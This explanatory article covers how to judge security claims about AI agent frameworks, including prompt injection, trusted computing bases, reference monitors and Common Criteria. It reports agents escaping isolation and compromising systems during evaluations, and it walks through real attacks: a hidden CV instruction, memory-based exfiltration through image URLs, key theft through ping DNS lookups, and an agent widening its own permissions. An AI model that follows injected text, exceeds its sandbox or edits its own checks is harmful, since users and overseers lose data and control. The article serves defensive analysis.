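# Security claims about AI agent frameworks: what is verified and what is only asserted

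## What is being claimed when an agent framework is called secure?

An AI agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal (Willison, 2025, *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*). The tools are software that lets the model, for example, search a mailbox, read a web page, run a command or write a file. The agent framework is the software that connects the model to its tools, data and memory and keeps the loop running. Developers describe their frameworks as secure, sandboxed, policy-enforced, audited or formally verified. To rely on one of these descriptions, a buyer needs to know what behaviour it rules out, against whom, and on what evidence.

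### The loop and the software around it

A language model by itself only produces text, so it cannot, for example, open a mailbox. The framework gives the model the user's request and a description of each available tool. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the framework runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model continues from there and may produce more tool requests before it produces an answer.

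*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to summarize what recent emails say about an event and save the summary to a file. The agent searches the user's email, retrieves messages and writes to the disk. It works out these steps as it reads, without a program written for the task. Each email it retrieves becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next step, so anyone who can email the user has some influence over what the agent does. Many frameworks also keep a memory, notes that carry over between sessions, so this influence can last.

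In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US standards institute NIST describes an agent system in much the same way, as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives it tools. Names for the scaffolding vary. Chase's *Agent Frameworks, Runtimes, and Harnesses* (2025) reserves "framework" for packages that give programmers building blocks, such as LangChain, CrewAI or the OpenAI Agents SDK. A "runtime" keeps long jobs running and stores their state, and a "harness" comes with prompts, planning tools and file access already in place. Chase admits that the lines between them are blurry. The distinctions matter little for security, since a tool request can become an action in any of these layers, and "agent framework" can refer to all of them.

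### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that makes the agent act against the wishes of its user or operator. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the system to ignore its instructions and approve him for interview, and the model may treat that line as an instruction rather than as data.

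Ordinary software has a similar-looking flaw called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and a carelessly written program passes them on as commands. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database engine can never interpret the input as a command. This works because databases treat commands and data differently. A language model, however, receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the CV as one run of tokens, and all it does is predict the next one. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. He warns readers about products that claim to "stop" it, and advises them to put their effort into limits outside the model on what the agent can do.

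Another difficulty is that agents often should follow instructions they find during a task. Christodorescu and colleagues point to tool documentation, which is useless unless it changes what the agent does. They also describe an agent that is asked to summarise one entry in a bug tracker, finds that the entry depends on another, and reasonably summarises both. A filter that removed every instruction from outside material would stop the agent from working properly.

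The consequences of an attack can outlast the session. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) analyses eleven real attacks, including one on the ChatGPT app for macOS in which instructions in an untrusted document or website got into the app's memory feature. According to the paper, the app then sent all the user's later conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the user's text.

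NIST notes that an agent framework can also have a faulty login or a memory-management bug, like any other program, and solving prompt injection would not fix these flaws.

### A firm's document agent

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a simple case, constructed for teaching without running an agent. A firm runs an agent that may read one folder of documents from one matter, summarise them, and email documents, some of them to people outside the firm. The user can confirm a message in the agent's chat window. A separate authorization server issues permissions, and every external email passes through the firm's mail gateway. The firm states that "a person approves every external email".

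Suppose one document in the folder came from the opposing side in a dispute and contains hidden instructions for the agent to send the whole folder to an outside address. Whether the firm's statement offers any protection depends on four things that people tend not to distinguish in everyday talk about security.

A **security property** is a statement of what a system must never allow, or must always do, under stated conditions. "No email goes to an outside address unless a person approved it first" is a security property. "No document goes to anyone but the client's lawyer" is a different one. A system can have the first property without the second, because an employee can approve an email that sends a document to the wrong person by mistake.

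A **policy** is the set of written rules that say which actions and information flows are allowed. The firm's policy would have to settle which addresses count as external and whether one approval can cover a batch of messages. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, an authorised user, administrator or developer sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads can make it allow more. A forbidden action does not violate the policy if the system blocks it before it happens. The property can therefore hold even if the model follows the hidden text, provided something outside the model stops the email. But enforcing a policy does not show that it captures what people wanted, and how to verify that remains an open research problem.

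A **threat model** lists what an attacker is assumed to be able and unable to do. In a common one for agents, the attacker controls web pages, documents or tool outputs but has no access to the inside of the model. This leaves out cases with no outside attacker. In the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents got around their isolation during internal evaluations and compromised systems at both companies. Passing every prompt-injection test would not have been evidence that a framework could prevent this. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* covers such cases by treating the model itself as a possible attacker, whatever the cause of its behaviour.

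**Assurance** is justified confidence that a system has a property. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will not show certain harmful behaviours, or will show them only at a very low, quantified rate. Even if the firm's agent had obtained approval for every email it sent, the firm would have no assurance of this property without evidence.

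### In every run, or at a stated rate

Some properties, such as those of the parameterised query, hold in every run as long as their conditions are met, while others hold most of the time. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a monitor that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, and observe that an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%.

How much the 1% matters depends on how often the attacker can try. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1%, this chance is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300.

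Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can mislead. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the report published with the model) gives results for 1,130 injection attacks on several models. A single attempt succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time. From this, the formula predicts a 38% success rate within 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 20.0%. For the older Claude Opus 4.8, the single-attempt rate was 0.5%, and the rate within 15 attempts was 5.5%, compared with a predicted 7.2%. Successes probably cluster in the scenarios where a model is weak, so further attempts in other scenarios add little. Whatever the reason, the risk from repeated attacks can't be calculated from a single-attempt rate alone, and any reported success rate has to include the number of attempts.

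Failure by accident also differs from failure under attack. Bloomfield and Rushby's example of failing "rarely" is no more than once in a million demands. A railway signal's demands come from the timetable, but when an agent is under attack, the attacker chooses the demands and will choose ones that make it fail. Christodorescu and colleagues write that a guarantee based on training a model never to do something holds only with a probability that changes with the inputs and context.

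If the firm's gateway refused to deliver any external email without a matching approval on record, the firm could make a claim about every run. The claim would still depend on the gateway working correctly, on there being no other route out, and on the rest of the trusted computing base, meaning the components whose failure could make the claim false. If the firm had only instructed the model to ask before emailing outsiders, it could at most claim that the model asks a certain percentage of the time, and only after measuring that percentage.

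### What the word has to name

The same model can appear almost fully resistant to attack or highly vulnerable, depending on the set-up. VentureBeat compared two of Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, an early-2026 model. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. In a graphical interface with extended thinking, which has the model write out its reasoning before acting, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

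Anthropic's tests of coding agents in the Opus 5 system card show how much detail can be lost when a result is given as a single percentage. Shade, an automated tool from the security firm Gray Swan, attacked the agents, with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The "probes" check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

| Model and setting | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios breached, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios breached, with probes |
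|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, thinking on | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Opus 5, thinking off | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, thinking on | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, thinking off | 17.44% | 38 of 40 | 4.11% | 26 of 40 |

With thinking on and no safeguards, Opus 5 resisted more than 99% of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in about a third of the scenarios. Turning thinking off made the older model much less resistant and the newer one, if anything, slightly more resistant, so advice about settings does not carry over from one version to the next.

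The comparison between the two models also needs some caution, because Anthropic optimised the attacker against earlier models and then transferred it to the latest ones, which can hide weaknesses specific to the newer models. In an older example from NIST, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks far better than its predecessor, but the success rate rose sharply when government testers developed new attacks for that model.

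Readers quickly lose sight of these qualifications. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on the browser agent had succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios, a result that applies only to one product, one set of scenarios and one attacker. The same article gave an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for the same model in Gray Swan's more general test.

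Comparisons across developers are harder still. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors (links to outside services) and gave a robustness score, where higher is better, while Anthropic reports attack success rates. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) cites a failure rate for GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% for attacks typed directly into the chat, and higher rates for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content. Attacks of the second kind matter most to an agent's user.

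Nobody can check the claim "our framework is secure" unless the person making it specifies a property, an attacker, a version and a configuration. A claim that includes all four is "This attacker succeeded in 0.18% of its attempts against Opus 5, with thinking on and probes enabled, in these 40 coding scenarios."

### Five kinds of support

Once a claim is specific, it can draw on several kinds of support, and they answer different questions.

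A developer's assertion, such as the firm's sentence about approvals, takes the least effort to produce. It shows what the firm is prepared to say in public, which matters if somebody later holds the firm to its words, but it adds no evidence about what the agent does.

A developer's own tests measure how often certain attacks succeeded under conditions the developer chose. Developers have access that outsiders lack, and can test a model before release with its safeguards off. They also pick the attacks. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that thousands of successful test attacks may be largely the same attack repeated, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

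Independent adversarial tests show whether skilled outsiders found a way in with a given amount of time and access. The government tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet are an example. A successful attack means that the tested version and set-up can be breached, but if the attackers fail, they may only have needed more time. Testing can also be partly independent and partly in-house. Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several developers helped build the benchmark of 1,130 attacks, but Anthropic published the scores for its own models.

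*Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, adopts a definition of certification in which an independent body states that a system has met criteria set beforehand, and it makes independent evaluation a prerequisite. Those criteria may not cover the buyer's concern. For example, a certificate for how a firm stores passwords would not help a client worried about emails.

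A proof shows that a property follows from stated assumptions, so the property holds in every run where those assumptions hold. Christodorescu and colleagues say that nobody can prove a language model will always enforce a policy correctly, which makes the software around the model the more promising subject for proof.

Another of the eleven attacks, on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, suggests that proof should not automatically rank above the other kinds of evidence. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but by an oversight it let `ping`, a command that checks whether another computer responds, run without approval. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and send them out inside the address lookup that `ping` triggers. Even a flawless proof that no command outside the permitted list could run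 without approval would not have prevented the leak, because the mistake was in the list. A few days of hostile testing might well have found that mistake.

Tests have the opposite weakness. They can reveal a bad entry in the list, but they cannot show that no unlisted command will get through. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that testing alone is insufficient for anything beyond everyday risks. Greater risks require someone to understand how the critical parts of the system work internally, which they consider infeasible at present for components built by machine learning.

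## Which components must be trusted for the claim to hold?

The firm claims that no email goes to an outside address unless a person approved it first. That claim depends on a good deal of unmentioned software. If the mail gateway has a bug, or if an attacker can edit the list of outside addresses, an unapproved email can leave even if the agent's developers made no mistake. The components whose failure could make the claim false form its trusted computing base (TCB). "Trusted" means only that the claim depends on the component, whether or not anyone has good reason to rely on it.

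Each security property has its own trusted computing base (TCB), so a developer's claim of a small TCB tells readers little unless it names the property. Suppose a firm claims that its agent sends no external email without approval, and that it keeps a record of every external email. The disk that stores the log is in the TCB of the record-keeping claim, because a disk fault could lose an entry. If the approvals are stored elsewhere, the disk is outside the TCB of the approval claim, because the same fault could not release an unapproved email.

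Christodorescu and colleagues define the term differently, as a component or assumption that the attacker cannot influence. That describes what a designer hopes for. Defining the term by failure is safer for checking a claim, because a component stays on the list even if an attacker turns out to be able to influence it, and the claim is then in doubt.

### The reference monitor

The idea of concentrating trust in one small component goes back to military computing. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force, dealt with computers that many people used at once, some of them without clearance for all the data on the machine. Users could write and run their own programs, so a hostile user could search the operating system for flaws and use them to take control. Operating systems of the time ran to 100,000 instructions or more, and all of that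 code had to be correct because it could reach any part of memory. Anderson reported successful break-ins on systems whose security was an afterthought or rested on the claim that all known bugs had been fixed.

Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a running program to use data, another program or a device. It checks whether the program's user is allowed that kind of access, such as reading or writing. Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism that does this. It must be tamper-proof, because nobody can rely on a check that others can alter. It must always be invoked, for every program including the operating system itself, which is now called complete mediation. And it must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests", which Anderson took to mean that someone could prove it correct.

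The three conditions only work together. A flawless monitor gives no protection if a program can reach the data by another path, and a monitor that covers every path is of little use as evidence if it is too large to examine. If all three conditions hold, only a small part of the system has to be shown correct, and the rest can contain bugs or even hostile code without breaking the property.

Anderson also warned that a monitor confines programs but does not define security. Someone must first specify the system's intended use, its operating environment, the threat, and who is allowed to do what. For an agent, much of this goes into the policy, so the policy is also part of the TCB.

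### Is the model inside the TCB?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a trusted computing base (TCB) that contains the host operating system, the sandboxing and isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor. If the system labels data to track where it flows, the TCB also includes the labels and the software that updates them. The language model is outside the TCB, and so are tools, except for any part of a tool that helps enforce the policy. The reference monitor can consist of several checkpoints, such as a gateway for tool calls and a proxy for network traffic, provided that together they check every relevant action before it happens and cannot be bypassed.

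The security argument assumes nothing about how the model behaves, so it should still hold if one model is replaced by another. However, this means the model counts as a possible attacker of the trusted computing base (TCB). Every TCB interface the model can reach has to withstand hostile input, just as an operating system has to handle any request from a hostile program safely.

Christodorescu and colleagues observe that the model is a central part of the trusted computing base (TCB) in many existing agents. If the only thing between a hidden instruction and an outgoing email is a prompt telling the model to ask first, the model is the reference monitor. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* shares several authors with that paper and differs mostly in recommending how to build agents rather than describing how people build them. It also counts the model in Microsoft 365 Copilot as part of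 that product's TCB.

Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a probabilistic TCB using the no-execute bit, a processor feature that stops a computer from running data as if it were code. Other defences can build on it because it works every time. They ask the reader to imagine building the same defences on a no-execute bit that works only with some probability. A second problem is that a language model computes with continuous quantities, whereas a conventional processor has a fixed set of separate instructions, and attackers can use optimisation methods to search for inputs that look harmless but lead to a forbidden action. Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that provable defences on such a base are "perhaps impossible". This is the judgement of experienced security researchers, but they do not prove it.

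Nobody has established a limit on an attacker's chances of making a language model produce a forbidden action. Removing the model's randomness would not provide one. A developer can make a model deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that an attacker can still find a different input that produces the forbidden action. Cryptography is a sound foundation even though it is probabilistic, because cryptographers can limit an attacker's chances of guessing a secret key, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard. Adding a second model as a guard does not provide a comparable limit, because there is no exact specification of what the guard should allow in every situation, so its correctness cannot be proved.

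A robust model is still worth having. The same paper accepts that defences inside the model can substantially reduce successful attacks, and that controls outside it take engineering effort and make the system slower and less useful. A model that rarely follows injected instructions makes fewer forbidden requests, which gives an attacker fewer chances to find a bug in the monitor.

The model's robustness matters most for harm from actions that the policy permits. Suppose hidden text in the opposing side's document makes the agent misstate a settlement offer in a summary for the user. A rule about outgoing email would not prevent this, because no email leaves the firm. The firm then depends on the model resisting the hidden text or the user reading the original document.

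### Moving the approval check

The trusted computing base (TCB) of the approval claim depends on whether the firm places its approval check in the agent's own process or at the mail gateway.

Suppose first that the check is a short function in the agent's process. Before running the email tool, the framework calls this function, which asks the user in the chat window and lets the tool run only after a "yes". *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an operating-system layer beneath agents, explains the weakness of this arrangement and identifies it in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit too. All code in a process shares the same memory and permissions, so a compromised plugin can change the policy, skip the check or call the email tool directly. Even if the function is only twenty lines long, the trusted computing base (TCB) includes the interpreter that runs it, the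 framework, and every package and plugin loaded alongside it.

Anderson had a similar worry about software from elsewhere. He pointed out that even if people with clearance wrote an application, somebody could have hidden a "trap door" in the software it ran on.

Now suppose the gateway does the check. The user approves a message on a page served directly by the authorization server. The server then signs a permission containing the recipient's address and a fingerprint of the message, which is a short code computed from its exact contents. The gateway delivers an email to an outside address only if a valid permission matches the email's recipient and contents. The table lists the TCB of the approval claim in each case.

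| Component | Check in the agent's process | Check at the mail gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter, framework, packages and plugins | Yes | No |
| Agent's chat window | Yes | No |
| Operating system of the agent's machine | Yes | No, if a separate machine closes the other routes out |
| Language model | Only if it can run code in the process | No |
| Policy, including the list of outside addresses | Yes | Yes |
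| User's device and login | Yes | Yes |
| Mail gateway and its operating system | Yes, for correct delivery | Yes, for delivery and for the check |
| Authorization server and its signing key | No | Yes |
| Network rules that close other routes out | No | Yes |

The second list improves on the first because it omits the packages and plugins, even though it is not much shorter. Packages and plugins come from many authors, change often, and handle the documents in which an attacker can hide text. With the check at the gateway, the firm can update a plugin without rechecking whether the security claim still holds.

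The components in the top rows stay out of the TCB only if every external email goes through the gateway and each approval reaches the gateway by a path that the agent's process cannot write to. If the gateway accepted confirmations from the chat window, which pass through the agent's process, any plugin could forge one, and the whole process would be back in the TCB.

The process must also have no other way to send mail, such as a password for a private webmail account. If the firm trusts all the code in the process, it relies on that code not to open another route. Otherwise, something outside the process has to block those routes, which is why the network rules appear only in the right-hand column. Indirect routes are easy to overlook. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, agents without direct internet access got a shared package service to make requests for them.

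The gateway does well on two of Anderson's conditions. Code in the agent's process cannot alter it, and every external email has to pass through it if the other routes are closed. It does less well on size, because a mail gateway is usually a large program that also filters spam and scans attachments. A fault in any of these functions might let a message through unchecked. The firm could put the check in a small separate program, but it would still depend on the gateway to call that program every time.

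The inventory should also include people. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists three ways they can undermine a sound design: a user approves a request he does not understand, an administrator writes too permissive a policy, or a developer introduces a bug into the monitor. If a user is careless, the approval claim still holds, but the claim that no document goes to the wrong person may not.

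That stronger claim would also need a larger TCB, because documents can leave by routes other than email. Data left through an image URL in the attack on ChatGPT's memory feature and through a DNS lookup in the attack on Claude Code. Neither would have passed through a mail gateway, so the firm would have to add whatever controls its web traffic and DNS lookups to the TCB.

### What a monitor can see

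Complete mediation also depends on where the monitor is placed because a monitor can only enforce rules about information it has access to. The firm's rule is about recipients, text and attachments, all of which the mail gateway can inspect. A network firewall may have access only to an encrypted connection to a server, and so cannot distinguish an approved message from an unapproved one.

The difficulty is greater for agents that operate a web browser, because their actions are clicks and keystrokes. A rule such as "do not click at this point on the screen" doesn't specify what the click will do. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a research system, ceLLMate, that instead checks the messages the browser sends to websites, where posting a comment looks different from reading one. It uses information from the websites' developers to interpret each message. That information is part of the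 TCB as defined here, since a wrong description could make the monitor allow a forbidden action.

Another research system, CaMeL, has the model write its plan as a program before anything happens. A separate interpreter then checks each step against the policy and runs only what the policy allows. This approach depends on tools whose names and inputs have a clear meaning, which is not true of a tool for moving a mouse.

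### Eleven attacks and the principles they violated

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sorts eleven real attacks by the security principles they violated. Tamper resistance and complete mediation correspond to two of Anderson's conditions. Least privilege means a component has only the permissions its task requires. Secure information flow means sensitive data reaches only the places it should. The "human" column marks designs that failed to allow for human mistakes.

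| Attack | Least privilege | Tamper resistance | Complete mediation | Information flow | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, data theft | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| Devin, exposed ports | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | – |
| ChatGPT, memory feature | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | – |
| Amp, command execution | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | – |
| DeepSeek, account takeover | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| Command-line tools, "Terminal DiLLMa" | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | – |
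| ChatGPT Operator, data theft | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ |
| Devin, leaked secrets | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | – |
| Cursor, "AgentFlayer" | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | – |
| Claude Code, data theft | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | – |
| Computer-use agents, "AI ClickFix" | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | ✓ |

The attack on Amp, a coding agent, exploited a failure of tamper resistance. Amp could edit the settings file that listed the commands it was allowed to run without asking, so injected text could get it to widen its own permissions. A monitor that enforced the list correctly could then still have approved the attacker's commands. The firm would make the same mistake if it kept its list of outside addresses in a folder the agent could write to.

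"Terminal DiLLMa" was a failure of complete mediation. Some command-line tools print a model's answer directly to the user's terminal, which treats certain character sequences as commands. Injected text led the model to produce such sequences. A monitor that checked only tool calls would have missed this, because the dangerous action was displaying the answer.

The table supports only limited conclusions. Information flow has a tick in every row, so that column does not distinguish one failure from another. The assignments also involve judgement, and the paper's case descriptions do not always match its table. The description of the ChatGPT memory attack adds least privilege, the one for Cursor adds tamper resistance and complete mediation, and the one for Operator names only information flow. Ten of the eleven attacks come from the blog of one researcher, Johann Rehberger, who co-wrote the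 paper with Christodorescu and colleagues. The counts reflect what he looked for and found, so they are not estimates of how common each failure is.

Even so, in six of the eleven, the agent had more power than its task needed, which violates least privilege. A monitor that enforced the existing permissions exactly would not have removed that power.

### Trusted but unverified kernels

The security claims of two frameworks from 2026 depend on a component called a "kernel", named after the core of an operating system. Each paper lists its kernel as trusted, but no one has verified either one.

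*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, which logs an agent's actions in a form meant to reveal later tampering. The paper's first assumption is that the kernel's code correctly implements the design. Zhang contrasts PunkGo's "verified kernel" with systems that trust the language model, but leaves machine-checked proof to future work. The evidence is a set of tests and proof sketches for five properties. In one test, Zhang changed a stored entry directly, and it no longer matched the fingerprint in the log. The threat model excludes an attacker with full control of the computer, who could stop the kernel, change the entries and rebuild all the fingerprints to match.

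A correct PunkGo kernel would also not be enough to support the firm's claim about approvals. The kernel records actions but does not carry them out. An agent runs commands itself and then reports the results, and the kernel checks the format of each report but not whether it is true. An agent could send an email and never report it. PunkGo has a step for a person to approve risky actions, but only isolation outside the kernel could stop an agent from acting without waiting for approval. Zhang leaves that isolation to whoever runs the agent.

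AgentKernel aims to control actions as well as record them. Agents are supposed to reach models, tools and storage only through three adapters. Zou and colleagues put the following in the TCB:

- a global registry that issues agents' identities
- the local kernel
- the three adapters
- the part of the Linux kernel that restricts what each tool can do
- the cryptographic methods

They explicitly do not claim that this trusted computing base is small. They assume that the host's operating system works correctly, call theft of the registry's signing key "catastrophic" for the identity system, and leave formal proofs to later papers.

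Zou and colleagues describe AgentKernel as "non-bypassable", which holds only if the agent has no other path to its tools. Their security analysis assumes this, and whoever deploys the system must make it true. If an agent keeps a password that lets it reach a tool directly, the guarantee no longer holds. Zou and colleagues also allow AgentKernel to run as a library inside the agent's application. That would bring back the weakness they criticise in other products, unless something outside the process withheld the passwords and network connections.

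AgentKernel excludes the agent's own model from the trusted computing base (TCB), but one of its input filters is a language model that looks for manipulative content. Any claim that manipulative content never reaches the agent would depend on this filter, so its TCB would include a probabilistic component. The limits on what a tool can do to the host have a firmer basis because the operating system enforces them, but a second model may help decide difficult cases before the limits are set.

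When a developer lists a kernel as trusted, every guarantee depends on the kernel being correct and nothing bypassing it. This is legitimate, and a published list shows outsiders what to examine, but someone still has to examine it. A few operating-system kernels have machine-checked proofs, so readers can reasonably ask whether the developer's kernel has one.

### What hardware attestation adds

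A client of the firm cannot see which program is running on the gateway, but hardware attestation can provide evidence. Before the machine starts a program, a protected part of the hardware computes a fingerprint of the code and signs it with a key that ordinary software cannot read. The client then compares the signed fingerprint with the fingerprint of the expected version. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* mentions attestation as a way to protect an operating system from malicious modification.

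A matching fingerprint shows which code the machine loaded, but it does not show that the code is correct. If the expected version of the gateway has a bug that lets one approval release two emails, the fingerprint will still match. An attested copy of Claude Code with `ping` on its permitted list would still have leaked keys. A fingerprint taken at start-up also does not cover later changes, such as an administrator's edit to a policy file the next day, unless the system measures that file too.

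Attestation also changes the trusted computing base (TCB). The client no longer has to trust the firm's statement about which version it runs, but does have to trust the hardware manufacturer, the signing key and whoever supplied the expected fingerprint.

In both PunkGo and AgentKernel, the hardware protection would come from a trusted execution environment, a processor feature that shields a program from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Zhang proposes running PunkGo's kernel inside one so that even an attacker with full control of the computer could not rewrite the log undetected. Zhang adds that someone outside would also need copies of the log's fingerprints for comparison, and leaves both measures to future work. Zou and colleagues suggest such an environment as an option for storing an agent's identity key, which would make the key harder to copy from a compromised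 machine. Their threat model excludes physical attacks and attacks that infer secrets from a processor's timing or power use.

Neither use shows whether the protected program has bugs. For that, the client needs someone to have examined the exact version the fingerprint identifies.

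## What do assurance levels and certificates measure?

A client who cannot examine the firm's gateway can rely on someone who has. Since the 1980s, governments have run schemes in which an evaluator examines a product against published criteria and awards it a grade or a certificate. Buyers can use the result without repeating the work, but only if they know which parts of the product the evaluator examined and under what assumptions, and they can't learn this from the grade alone.

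### From the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

The US Department of Defense published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book because of its cover, in 1983. It drew on Anderson's reference monitor and sorted operating systems into classes from D up to A1. Each class required both a set of security features and a standard of evidence, so a system could not earn a high class for good evidence alone. This suited military computers, whose main job was to keep classified data from people without clearance, but worked poorly for firewalls and payment cards, which need different features.

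In the early 1990s, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK created their own criteria, ITSEC. The developer stated what the product was supposed to do, and evaluators separately graded how good the evidence was, from E0 to E6. North American and European governments later merged their criteria, and a recent edition of the result, Common Criteria (2022), keeps this separation.

An evaluation covers a defined target of evaluation, which can be a whole product, one component, or a product in one configuration. The developer describes it in a document called a Security Target, which also lists threats, assumptions about the product's surroundings, and two sets of requirements. Functional requirements specify what the product must do, such as refusing to deliver an email without a valid approval. Assurance requirements specify the evidence needed to show that it does so, such as design documents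 and test results.

A Protection Profile does a similar job for a whole type of product. For example, a government agency can write one for firewalls, and any developer can then have a firewall evaluated against it. Usually the developer pays an accredited laboratory to evaluate the product, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

### What each level adds

Developers can take their assurance requirements from seven ready-made packages, the Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs). The last column of the table shows how strong an attacker the evaluator considers, based on factors such as skill, time and equipment.

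| Level | Main evidence added | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1, functionally tested | Basic description of the interfaces, user guidance, the evaluator's own tests, search for publicly known weaknesses | Basic |
| EAL2, structurally tested | Basic design, description of the security architecture, the developer's test results, a sample of which the evaluator confirms | Basic |
| EAL3, methodically tested and checked | More complete test coverage, controls against tampering during development | Basic |
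| EAL4, methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Complete description of the interfaces, design broken down into modules, source code of the security functions | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5, semi-formally designed and tested | Design descriptions in a restricted notation with defined meanings, well-structured code | Moderate |
| EAL6, semi-formally verified design and tested | Formal model of selected security policies, complete mapping between design and code, minimal complexity | High |
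| EAL7, formally verified design and tested | Formal specification and high-level design, confirmation of all the developer's tests | High |

A higher level does not always mean evaluation against a stronger attacker. EAL2 and EAL3 require more evidence than EAL1 but use the same basic attacker, and EAL7 uses the same attacker as EAL6. The attacker at EAL4 is only one step above basic. A firm whose documents would interest a well-funded opponent therefore learns little from an EAL4 certificate about whether the product would resist that opponent.

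Cost also limits the assurance level that buyers can expect. According to Common Criteria, EAL4 is probably the highest level that a developer can afford to reach with an existing product line. EAL7 is practical only for products with a narrow security function that suits extensive formal analysis. An agent framework with hundreds of packages, written without evaluation in mind, is therefore a poor candidate for the upper levels, while a small approval check is a better one.

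Developers may add requirements to a level, and often advertise the result with a plus sign, as in "EAL4+". A buyer cannot tell from the plus sign what the developer added. The addition may be only a procedure for handling reported flaws, which is useful but does not strengthen the design. Developers cannot claim a level if they omit any of its requirements. ISO (2026) published a new edition of the packages in April, so a buyer should also check which edition a certificate cites.

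### Same level, different claims

An EAL grades the evaluation, not the security of the product. Suppose two mail gateways both have EAL4 certificates. The first gateway's Security Target requires an approval to match only the recipient, while the second's requires it to match the recipient and the contents. With the first gateway, an attacker who controls the agent could get a harmless message approved and then attach the whole folder. The evaluator could still correctly certify the first gateway, because its developer never claimed to prevent this.

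The assumptions matter just as much, as Windows 2000 shows. Microsoft obtained an EAL4 certificate for it in 2002, with flaw-handling procedures added. The Security Target followed a US government Protection Profile for systems with ordinary access controls. That profile assumed that users cooperated, that administrators were competent and not hostile, and that any other computers the system communicated with were under the same management and security policy. It was meant to protect against accidental or casual attempts to break in, and it ruled out use against determined, well-funded attackers.

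Most offices connected their Windows machines to the internet, where other computers were not under the same management. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in a network service of Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The worm did not make the certificate false, because the certificate assumed that connected computers were under the same management. But the certified product contained the flaw, and the evaluation had not led to a fix.

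An agent developer could exclude prompt injection from an evaluation in the same way, by assuming that every document the agent reads has a trustworthy author. The evaluator would then have no reason to test the agent against hidden instructions, and the certificate would not help a firm that receives documents from the opposing side.

If two products have the same functional requirements and assumptions, the one with the higher EAL has better evidence behind it. It is reasonable to expect fewer exploitable flaws in it, although there is little published evidence of this.

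### A Security Target for the firm's gateway

The firm's gateway could go through such an evaluation. The table sketches a Security Target for the design in which an authorization server signs a permission for each approved message.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Target of evaluation | Mail gateway with its approval check, one version in one configuration |
| Outside the target | Language model, agent framework, plugins, authorization server, user's device, network rules |
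| Threats | Hostile code or hidden instructions cause the agent to send an unapproved email to an outside address, or to change a message after its approval |
| Assumptions | Network rules close all other routes out; the server signs only after the user approves; administrators keep the list of outside addresses correct |
| Functional requirements | Deliver an outside email only with a valid permission for its exact recipient and contents; accept each permission once; deliver nothing if the check fails; record each decision |
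| Assurance requirements | EAL4 with flaw-handling procedures |

The evaluator can test the gateway by sending a message without a permission, reusing an old permission, changing one character of an attachment, writing an outside address in an unusual form, or crashing the check while a message is waiting. Each test has a clear correct result, so the evaluator can tell whether the gateway passed.

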